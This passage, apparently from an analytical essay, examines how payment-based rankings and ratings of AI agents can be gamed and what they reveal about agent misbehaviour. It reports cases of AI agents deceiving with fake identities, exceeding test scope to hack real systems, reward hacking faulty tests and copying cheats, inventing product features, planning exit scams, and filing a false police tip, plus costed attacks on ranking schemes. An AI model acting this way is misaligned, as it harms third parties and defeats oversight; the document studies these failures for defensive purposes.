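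### Why counting payments fails

The simplest approach is to rank providers by number of payments, as some public x402 rankings do. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made on the Base blockchain from September 2025 to June 2026. In 21.2% of these payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop. Another 63.8% went between wallets that seemed to be linked, usually because the same source had funded them.

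Some of the linked wallets may belong to a company that manages agents for real customers, so not all of their payments are fake, but the payments from these wallets can't count as independent choices. Faking payments is also cheap. One operator's wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which sent back all but $6,917 of the money, so each payment cost about 0.02 cents.

### Three ways to score a new provider

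Anduin gives each buyer its own ranking. Suppose the buyer has paid one known provider an amount *w*. Another buyer, *i*, has paid that provider *a*<sub>i</sub> and a new provider *c*<sub>i</sub>. Buyer *i* can pass on trust worth no more than the smaller of these two payments. If *n* other buyers have paid both providers, the three formulas reduce to

flow score = min(*w*, Σ min(*a*<sub>i</sub>, *c*<sub>i</sub>)),

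summed score = Σ min(*w*, *a*<sub>i</sub>, *c*<sub>i</sub>),

amplified score = min(*nw*, Σ min(*a*<sub>i</sub>, *c*<sub>i</sub>)),

where Σ means adding up over the other buyers. With several known providers, the flow and amplified scores require a "maximum flow" calculation, which works out how much water could pass through a network of pipes if each payment were a pipe of that width.

In the example that *Anduin* gives, the buyer has paid the known provider $4. One other buyer has paid the known and new providers $8 each, and a second has paid them $1 each. The new provider's scores are

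flow: min(4, 8 + 1) = 4,

summed: min(4, 8, 8) + min(4, 1, 1) = 5,

amplified: min(2 × 4, 8 + 1) = 8.

The flow score can't exceed the buyer's own $4, so the second customer adds nothing. Under the summed score, each of the other buyers has a separate $4 allowance. The larger customer uses all $4 and the smaller one uses $1. The amplified score pools the two allowances, so the larger customer can also use the $3 that the smaller one leaves over.

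### Why fake buyers have to spend real money

An attacker who owns the new provider can make *c*<sub>i</sub> as large as it likes, because its fake buyers' payments come straight back. It can't recover *a*<sub>i</sub>, which goes to an honest provider. None of the three formulas gives a fake buyer credit for more than *a*<sub>i</sub>, so if all the new provider's customers are fake,

score ≤ *a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> + … = *m*,

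where *m* is the total that the fake buyers have spent at the known provider. A thousand fake buyers who spend a cent each can produce a score of at most $10, and so can ten who spend a dollar each. To beat the amplified score of 8 in the example, an attacker must spend more than $8 at the known provider.

Collaborative filtering, the standard method behind "customers who bought this also bought", has no such limit. It counts how many of the known provider's customers have also paid the new one, however little they paid. Each fake customer therefore costs only two tiny payments, one to each provider, plus transaction fees.

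### The test on 813 buyers

Circle's researchers collected 66 million x402 payments made on 16 blockchains between March and August 2026. The payments totaled $6.1 million, and the median was one cent. They ranked providers using data from the 90 days up to 21 June, then checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the following 30 days. They also calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to put its own provider at the top of the buyers' rankings.

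| Ranking method | Buyer's actual next choice came first | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of a top-25 place for all | Cost of first place for the largest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 | Not given |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 | $1.86 |
| Flow score | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 | $289 |
| Summed score | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 | $289 |
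| Amplified score | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 | $291 |

An accuracy of 23% is well above chance, since the average buyer had 381 candidates and a random guess would have been right about 0.3% of the time. But this version of the amplified score predicted no better than collaborative filtering. A variant that gives less weight to very large payments reached 23.6%, or about three more correct predictions out of 813 than collaborative filtering. Anduin's advantage is that it costs 23 times as much to rig. The $8,259 is a fifth of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers had spent.

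The flow score predicts badly because so many providers reach its ceiling. It gave several candidates the same score for 78% of buyers.

The 813 are also an unusual group. Of 136,646 buyers in the 90-day record, only 3,656 paid anyone in the next 30 days, and only 813 of those first paid an established provider they hadn't used before. The researchers removed wallets' payments to themselves but don't describe removing payments between linked wallets, so some of the 813 wallets may belong to sellers. This is probably a small problem, because wallets in the large fleets that Ling and colleagues found mostly paid a single address and rarely tried new providers.

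### Large buyers are cheap to target

An attacker wouldn't need to fool all 813 buyers. Taking first place in the largest buyer's ranking would cost $291, or 2.3% of the $12,612 that buyer had spent. Fooling the top 79 buyers, who accounted for 91% of the spending, would cost $5,490. Fooling the other 734 would cost a further $2,769, nearly three-quarters of the $3,765 they had spent between them. Relative to spending, Anduin therefore gives the most protection to the smallest buyers, who are the least worth attacking.

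This follows from the formula, because the attacker only has to beat the leading honest provider's score, which depends partly on what other customers have paid and can be low even if the buyer is rich. First place doesn't guarantee a sale, but an attacker who won a tenth of the largest buyer's business would take in about $1,260. If buyers' agents choose from a shortlist of 25 instead of always picking the top provider, the attacker can get onto every buyer's shortlist for $554.

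The attacker also receives the data it pays for, so a company that already buys $291 of data a month from a popular provider could route those purchases through fake buyers and pay almost nothing extra.

The cost estimates also depend on who pays the transaction fees. The proof counts only money paid to honest providers, but the attack test gave every payment an extra $0.017 of credit for its fee, on the assumption that the attacker paid it. In x402 the facilitator often pays the fee instead. An attacker would then get $0.027 of credit for spending one cent, so an attacker making many small payments might spend well under half of the $8,259. Anduin could prevent this by counting only the payments themselves, which would reduce accuracy only slightly, to 22.5%.

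### If a known provider is dishonest

The proof assumes that every provider the buyer already uses is honest. This is a strong assumption in a market of strangers, where an attacker could offer a useful, cheap service to get its first payment.

Suppose the attacker secretly owns the provider that the buyer paid $4. The attacker creates a hundred fake buyers, and each pays $4 to that provider and $4 to the attacker's new one. The attacker gets all $800 back. The new provider's summed and amplified scores both reach $400, for about $3.40 in fees at the rate used in the test. Its flow score stays at $4, because that score can't exceed the buyer's own spending. The flow score therefore resists this attack but is a poor guide to what buyers want, while the summed and amplified scores predict well but fail badly when the attacker owns a provider the buyer has paid.

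A buyer could reduce the danger by starting from providers it has checked itself, or by ignoring those it has paid only once or twice. That would leave it with less information. In the data, 51% of the buyer-provider pairs with any payments have only one.

### What the payment record leaves out

A buyer with no payment history gets no ranking from Anduin, and a new provider has no score until someone who shares a known provider with the buyer tries it. *Anduin* suggests that new buyers start with a curated list of providers, but they then have to trust whoever compiles it. Even among the 813 buyers, about 9% next paid a provider that wasn't on their list of candidates. If several agents share a wallet, their payment histories are also mixed together.

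Anduin needs providers to have customers in common, but Ling and colleagues compared the customers of the 40 busiest addresses on Base and found that the median pair shared none. Many of those addresses receive money mainly from their own operators' wallets, so ordinary services may share more customers.

The public record could also become less detailed. Circle's *How batched settlement works* describes a service that collects signed payments privately, calculates the net change in each balance and records the changes together. This makes payments of less than a cent affordable, but net balances don't show who paid whom. Circle could calculate rankings from its private records, but buyers would then have to trust Circle, which a public record was supposed to make unnecessary.

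Even a complete record would show demand rather than quality. The test measured whether Anduin could predict buyers' choices, not whether those choices were good. A customer who pays for a worthless forecast and never returns still raises the seller's score. The proof assumes that any honest customer's payment is a sign of genuine service, so it doesn't cover a seller that attracts real customers and cheats them.

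Repeat business is better evidence. When the researchers counted the separate days on which a buyer paid a provider, the amplified score's accuracy rose to 25.5%. An attacker would have to keep its fake buyers active for weeks to match a long record, although the researchers couldn't express that delay in dollars. But repeat customers can reveal only the faults they notice. An agent may keep buying from a service that returns accurate forecasts but secretly copies its user's data.

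### AgentValve limits the amount at risk

AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in October 2026, limits how much money an agent can lose by trusting the wrong provider. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust, in dollars, to agents it knows. A payment to a stranger can go ahead only if one or more chains of these links together have enough unused trust to cover it.

Suppose agent E wants to pay C $5. E doesn't know C, but E trusts B for at least $5 and B trusts C for at least $5. The payment goes through, and AgentValve reserves $5 of trust on both links so nobody else can use it. If E later reports good service, AgentValve releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link from E to C worth $5. If E gives a neutral report, or no report by the deadline, AgentValve releases the reserved trust without adding a link. If E reports bad service, AgentValve permanently removes $5 of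 trust from both links.

If honest agents have extended $20 of trust to a group of cheats, the cheats can put at most $20 of the honest agents' money at risk at any one time. Creating 10,000 more identities doesn't raise that limit, because every chain from an honest agent to a cheat must still cross one of the links that make up the $20. A new provider gets its first trust by paying a non-refundable fee. In return, one of a set of agents that the system assumes to be honest extends it the same amount of trust.

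However, the $20 limit applies at any one time, not to total losses. If buyers don't realise they have been cheated before the deadline, AgentValve releases the trust and the cheats can use it again, so fifty rounds of unnoticed fraud could cost honest agents $1,000. Cheats can also earn more trust by behaving well for a while.

Malicious buyers are another problem because their false complaints destroy trust between honest agents. AgentValve limits this damage in proportion to what the attackers have paid honest agents. If chains can have up to ten links, each dollar paid can destroy at most $9 of trust. A malicious buyer can also tie up trust by repeatedly leaving its payments unresolved until the deadline. Zhang and colleagues leave that problem for future work.

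Agents may not yet have enough links for the system to be useful. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 participants from real Ethereum transfers and sampled 100 possible payments. Only 50 could go ahead with chains of up to ten links, and 44 of the other 50 would have failed with chains of any length. Nearly all the payments succeeded in a denser simulated network. Approving a common payment on Ethereum costs between $0.04 and $0.21, and reporting on it costs a few cents more. The x402 payments in the data for *Anduin* averaged about nine cents, so AgentValve makes more sense for a $50 purchase than for a single forecast.

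Anduin and AgentValve could be used together. Anduin would help a buyer choose a provider, and AgentValve would limit the loss if the choice is bad. Anduin is much easier to adopt because it uses payments that people already make, while AgentValve requires agents to send their payments through a new system.

### Deposits and paid evaluators

A provider could also put down a deposit that it loses if it cheats. This would make fake providers expensive to create and give honest ones something to lose, but someone has to decide whether a provider cheated. The deposit also ties up money. At 5% interest, a $100 deposit costs a provider $5 a year, which is what it would earn from 500 one-cent sales.

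An independent evaluator can check the work itself, which payment records can't do. ERC-8183, another proposed Ethereum standard, holds the buyer's money until an evaluator has judged the job. But *Anduin* notes that evaluators' fees and minimum amounts, such as $1, are far larger than a typical one-cent payment.

Random checks would cost less. If an evaluator charges $1 and checks one payment in a thousand, the cost is a tenth of a cent per payment. A provider that cheats on every one-cent sale would gain about $10 on average before a check caught it. A deposit of more than $10 would make cheating unprofitable, as long as the evaluator is honest and can recognise bad work. At the same rate of checking, a provider that could steal $100 from each customer would need a deposit of more than $100,000, so larger purchases need more frequent checks.

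ERC-8004's validation registry is meant to record checks like these. Xiong and colleagues describe three kinds it could support. Other agents could repeat the job with their own money at stake, a cryptographic proof could confirm that a particular AI model produced the answer, or secure hardware could verify which program ran. A proof that the right model ran doesn't show that its answer was correct. Repeating the job roughly doubles the computation and works poorly for tasks with no single right answer, such as a translation or a restaurant recommendation.

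## What can ratings reveal about a misbehaving AI agent?

Payment records and deposits can make ratings of AI agents more expensive to fake, but even an honest rating covers only what the rater noticed. Yelp reviews helped predict cockroaches in New York restaurants but were little use for predicting pesticide violations. An AI agent's customers similarly fail to notice some of the worst things it can do.

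### Which failures would a customer notice?

The table sorts failures by whether the person or agent on the other side of the deal would notice them.

| Failure | Example | Would the customer notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor service | A translation agent returns garbled text | Usually, and at once |
| Overcharging | An agent charges one customer three times its normal price | Only by comparing prices |
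| Hidden harm to third parties | A research agent breaks into a stranger's server to finish a job | Rarely |
| Rare severe acts | A coding agent deletes a customer's database once in 10,000 jobs | Yes, but almost every earlier customer saw nothing wrong |
| Good conduct until the stakes are high | An agent makes 500 small payments honestly, then steals a large one | Yes, but too late |

Ratings are well suited to exposing poor service. They can also expose overcharging if customers report what they paid. Harm to third parties is much harder to detect this way, because the customer may be happy with the result.

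A high rating may not reveal that an agent misbehaved, as a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) illustrates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. It used fake identities to deceive people and tried to plant malicious code, according to Liu and Gold in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*. AISI had allowed internet access and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards, so nine in 43 is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. But a customer who had ordered the data and received it might well have given the agent five stars.

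### What 300 clean dealings can rule out

Suppose an agent fails in a share *p* of its dealings, and each dealing is independent of the others. The chance of *n* clean dealings in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 clean dealings, the 95% upper confidence bound on an agent's rate of misbehavior is about 1%. The true rate could be higher, but then the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record.

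If 90% of the 300 records are fake, the 30 real ones rule out only failure rates above about 10%. That share is plausible, since Xiong and colleagues traced more than 90% of the ratings on two blockchains to possibly coordinated reviewers. Most agents also have far fewer than 300 ratings. Rated agents on Base had an average of about four each in May 2026, and four clean dealings rule out only failure rates above 53%.

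Customers also have to notice the failures. If a share *g* of the records is genuine and customers notice a share *s* of failures, the bound becomes roughly

*p* ≈ 3 / (*gsn*).

With 300 genuine records and customers who notice one failure in ten, the bound is again about 10%. If customers notice one failure in ten and 90% of the 300 records are fake, the records rule out almost no failure rate. When customers can't notice a failure at all, *s* is zero, and even a million honest five-star ratings provide no evidence of how often it happens.

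Detecting rare failures takes a very long record. An agent that deletes a database once in 10,000 jobs has a 97% chance of completing 300 jobs without deleting one. It would take about 30,000 jobs without a deletion to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. A popular agent could do that many in a day, so a few large services could build such a record, but the thousands of small ones could not.

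Predicting an agent's behavior from its ratings assumes that the next transaction will resemble the earlier ones. An agent that intends to steal the first payment above $1,000 will handle every smaller payment honestly, so three hundred honest five-cent sales are no evidence about what it will do with a payment that large.

### When the record describes a different agent

A clean record can also describe a model that is no longer in use, because a provider can replace the model behind an agent without changing the agent's name or identity number. A bad update can change an agent's behaviour overnight, as OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did. If an agent receives 100 ratings a month and gets a new model every month, at most 100 of its ratings describe the current model, even if it has 10,000 clean ratings in total. The upper bound on the current model's failure rate therefore never falls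 below 3%.

Tying each agent to a responsible party would make it harder for owners to abandon a bad record by registering again, but it wouldn't reveal whether an agent's model had changed.

One response is to give old ratings less weight. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service where agents look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it, then rate it afterwards. Cairn halves the weight of each rating every three days. If an agent has no recent ratings, its score moves back towards 0.5 and the confidence in that score towards zero, which Cairn treats as a lack of evidence.

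Cairn also prevents one rating from doing much damage. It starts each agent with the equivalent of one good and one bad rating, and calculates

score = *c* × *μ* + (1 − *c*) × 0.5,

where *μ* is the average rating, including those two starting ones, and *c* is the confidence. If the recent ratings have a total weight of *n*, the confidence is *n* / (*n* + 3). One rating of zero for a new agent makes *μ* one-third and *c* one-quarter, so the score falls only from 0.5 to 0.458. In the ERC-8004 registry, by contrast, one extreme value can ruin an agent's average.

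Fading also discards useful evidence. Even if an agent receives ten perfect ratings a day for years, their combined weight never exceeds that of about 43 fresh ones. By the rule above, that supports an upper bound on the failure rate no lower than about 7%. Faster fading reveals a change sooner but leaves too little evidence to assess rare failures. Tying each record to a particular version of the agent would avoid some of this loss, if providers honestly declared their updates.

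### Debugging records and security audits

An agent's success at one kind of task may also be poor evidence of how well it will do another. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives the example of a customer who needs an audit of a financial program that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks, with a 92% success rate according to automated tests, and ten security audits, which only automated scanners checked. A newer agent has done 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and human experts judged 85% of its audits successful. A single overall score would rank the first agent higher, although it has hardly any relevant experience.

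Chishti and colleagues propose a separate record for each type of work, with more weight for recent results and stricter checks. A customer with a security job would see only the security records. An agent with weak evidence might have to put down a larger deposit or start with less important audits.

This would make records more relevant but much shorter. The experienced debugger's record would shrink from 510 completed tasks to ten. Even the newer agent's 30 expert-checked audits are compatible with a true failure rate of around 30%, so they offer little reassurance to someone with $10 million at stake. New agents would have to earn a separate reputation for each type of work. Chishti and colleagues also warn that agents could learn to pass known tests without becoming competent, or collude with the people or agents who check their work.

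An agent can also inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out. Keeping separate records for debugging and auditing wouldn't prevent this, because the agent could still accept only easy audits.

Chard and colleagues likewise expect an agent's record on one task to be a poor guide to its work on others. They think observations about shared tools transfer better, because a data service that returns stale figures to one agent will probably return them to everyone. This seems right, but neither paper measures how well success at one task predicts success at another.

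### Do ratings make agents behave better?

Ratings could still be useful if the threat of a bad one made agents behave. Two experiments in simulated markets have tested this.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play both buyers and sellers. Each seller knew whether its product was good, but buyers found out only after paying. An honest sale of a good product earned $4. Selling a poor product as a good one earned $6 and cost the buyer $4. Buyers then gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and everyone could see the seller's totals.

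The researchers asked sellers about their plans before they acted. Every seller planned to cheat near the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it, and 63% planned to return under a new identity. The questions may have suggested some of these plans to the model. But human traders do something similar. Lei and colleagues cite earlier research on eBay, where negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left.

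With ratings alone, about 46 of 357 sales (13%) were counterfeits. In another version, sellers could also guarantee a product by putting down a deposit, which was $8 for a product they advertised as good. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge a guaranteed product and would receive the deposit if the seller had lied. Counterfeits fell to 14 of 462 sales (3%), and both buyers and sellers did better. The reason is easy to see from the payoffs. If buyers challenge a share *q* of false claims, a lie earns an average of

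6 − 8*q*

dollars, which is less than the honest $4 once buyers challenge more than a quarter of them.

These results come from five runs with a model released in 2024, and they were not very stable. When sellers could talk to one another and faced financial pressure, they sold only seven to ten counterfeits with ratings alone. Under pressure from a price war, deposits made almost no difference, as sellers sold eight counterfeits with them and about ten without. The experiment didn't include a market without ratings, so it can't show how much cheating the ratings prevented. Lying always paid more in a single sale, so presumably either the ratings prevented some cheating or the model was inclined to be honest anyway.

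Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied agents that write product listings, using real catalogues and four models released in 2024 and 2025. Even when told to be honest, the agents invented 63–80% of the features they added under competitive pressure. AI buyers chose a listing padded with false features over an honest one at least 80% of the time.

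The simulated platform couldn't check the claims and saw only customers' complaints, some of them mistaken. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that lowers a seller's reputation by

*k*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*),

where *D* is the complaint rate, *r* is the seller's current reputation between 0 and 1, and *k* sets the overall severity. The platform forgives complaints up to *τ*, a little above the rate that honest sellers receive by mistake. It punishes highly rated sellers more severely because customers scrutinise them less. With *λ* at 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much for each excess complaint as one with none.

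The penalty reduced dishonest agents' sales, while honest sellers kept all of theirs. (A strong flat penalty cut honest sellers' sales by 9%.) But by itself, the penalty barely changed how much the agents invented. They became more honest only when the software also added a short note to their instructions after their rating fell, prompting them to reconsider what might have caused the drop. When the note stayed in place, invented features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two worst models, and by 17 and 34 points for the others. A generic note with the same timing had no effect, and explaining the link between lies, ratings and sales in every round had a much smaller effect.

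The agent's owner would have to install that note, and an owner who profits from the lies has no reason to. But the experiment left out the owner's reaction to ratings. An owner who sees sales collapse may rewrite the agent's instructions or switch to another model. Ratings may therefore discipline agents mainly through the people who run them, as long as those people can't just open a new account.

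The penalty also depends on misled customers complaining. In the main set-up, honest sellers received complaints from 5% of customers by mistake and the platform forgave up to 7.5%. A careful liar can avoid any penalty by inventing a share of its added features equal to

0.025 / (*d* − 0.05),

where *d* is the share of misled customers who complain. If 30% complain, the liar can invent 10% of its features. If 10% complain, it can invent half, and if 7.5% or fewer complain, it can invent everything. So the scheme fails for exactly those lies that customers rarely detect.

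### Can agents judge one another?

Agents could supply many more ratings than people do. Chard and colleagues built an add-on that has a small AI model rate every tool an agent uses, at almost no cost. In simulations, the resulting scores differed from agents' true success rates by an average of only 0.017. The system also identified 95% of agents that behaved well at first and then turned bad, though only after the bad behaviour had begun. It stopped working once dishonest raters approached half of the total.

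Successfully avoiding bad agents can also hide the evidence against them. When the simulated agents refused to deal with anyone below a certain score, the suspects received no new ratings and their old ones faded. The F1 score for detecting liars was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random, but 0.07 with the cutoff. Agents that search Cairn for a tool are also less likely to find warnings. The tool behind a recorded task appeared in the top five results 34% of the time if most of its reviews were negative, compared with 72% for other tools.

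AI judges may still do better than popularity. Chard and colleagues had a model rate three comments by each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, the social network for agents. The ratings barely correlated with the agents' upvotes or "karma", the site's measure of standing. A second model mostly agreed with the first, though two AI judges can make the same mistakes.

A shared record can also encourage bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on coding agents, mostly with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each problem included a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules forbade tricking the tests and required agents to report any problem they couldn't solve. Agents that cheated wrote code that gave the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

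Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could read their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The label acted as social proof, but the check couldn't distinguish a correct program from a trick.

A better judge, an AI reviewer that read the code, approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. The record still showed them how to do it. A public rating that describes exactly how an agent cheated could have the same effect.

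Warnings worked well if they came early. When a record contained one cheat without a label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent, and to 2 after a second warning. But when the cheat was already labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. This suggests that when agents read ratings, a complaint posted after a lot of praise may have little influence on them.

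Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

Models also differ in whether they report cheats or copy them. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, as a good judge should. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. In a real incident, OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop the others.

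### A false tip to the police

Agents can also submit false reports through the channels that people use to report wrongdoing. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of those pages had a form for tips about the murder.

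The tip went to spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says the company had found it in its own test logs on 28 September, ten weeks after the event.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form among four kinds of unintended behaviour, and says the known cases had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for a single tip that went to a spam folder. But a police tip line, like a review site, relies on people reporting what they have seen. No one had paid for this false report or gained from it, so making forgery more expensive wouldn't have prevented it. If agents often sent false tips, investigators would have to spend time on invented witnesses or filter more strictly and risk losing real ones.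 A complaints page about AI agents would be just as vulnerable to false reports.

No rating could have revealed the incident either, because there was no customer to leave one. The police had no reason to suspect that an AI model had written the tip.

### Logs, incident reports and tests

Other records cover much of what ratings miss, but each depends on someone who may be unwilling or unable to expose a failure.

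| Record | What it can reveal | Who controls it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Faults that customers notice | The platform, or nobody on an open blockchain | Fake accounts, or praise for an agent that harmed someone else |
| Activity logs | Nearly everything an agent did, including harm to third parties | The developer or operator | Missing or altered entries, or a search that overlooks something |
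| Incident reports | Serious failures that became known | Whoever discloses them, and the site that collects them | Silence from companies, or false reports |
| Independent tests | Dangerous behaviour that testers deliberately provoke | The tester, usually with the developer's cooperation | An agent that behaves differently in tests, or a developer that trains it to pass them |

Logs cover the most behaviour, but someone has to search them well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January, which came to light in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found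 the same four cases and nothing else as serious. Four cases in 481 million are far too few for customer ratings to detect. But outsiders have to trust a company's search of its own records by its own model, and someone who runs an agent on a private computer may keep no logs.

Incident reports make some of this public. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, lists three affected organisations because it dates from early September, before Anthropic published the fourth case. The entry is an AI-generated summary and not an official OECD view. A monitor like this can publicise a failure only after someone has disclosed it.

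Independent tests can reveal misconduct before a customer is harmed. AISI saw serious misconduct within 43 runs because it had given the model a difficult task and the means to misbehave. The security company Gray Swan publicly tracks how often different companies' agents cheat in its tests. Such tests can create the high-stakes situations that an agent's ordinary record lacks. However, they cover a limited set of scenarios, and a result for one version of an agent may not hold for the next. AISI's test also affected real people, so testing has its own risks.

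### What would be lost if ratings failed?

Hardly anyone will test or audit a small translation agent that charges five cents, so ratings may be the only outside check on most such services. Without them, buyers would probably stay with large companies they already know, and good new services would find it harder to win their first customers. Buyers would also have no way to warn one another about a bad agent, so it could keep disappointing people. Developers would lose early signs of trouble, such as the user feedback that may have helped OpenAI notice the flattery in GPT-4o.

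A sceptic could reply that ratings were never fit for safety monitoring, so monitoring loses little as they become less reliable. Customers rate how satisfied they are and rarely mention safety, and the users who tried the flattering GPT-4o before its launch seemed to like it. The people an agent harms may never have dealt with it, and an agent that is waiting for a bigger opportunity to misbehave will have an excellent record until then. On this view, a good rating is worse than no rating if it persuades someone to give an agent access to a bank account.

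This view is right that good ratings can't clear an agent of suspicion. It is less convincing about complaints, because one confirmed failure can reveal much more than a long clean record. Suppose an agent should commit a severe act no more than once in a million dealings. Three hundred clean dealings can't show that it meets this standard. But if it does, the chance of even one such act in 300 dealings is at most 0.03%, so one confirmed case is a strong reason to stop using it. Anyone can invent a complaint, so someone would have to check it against logs or payment records before acting on it. Customers can't do that themselves when the operator holds the logs.
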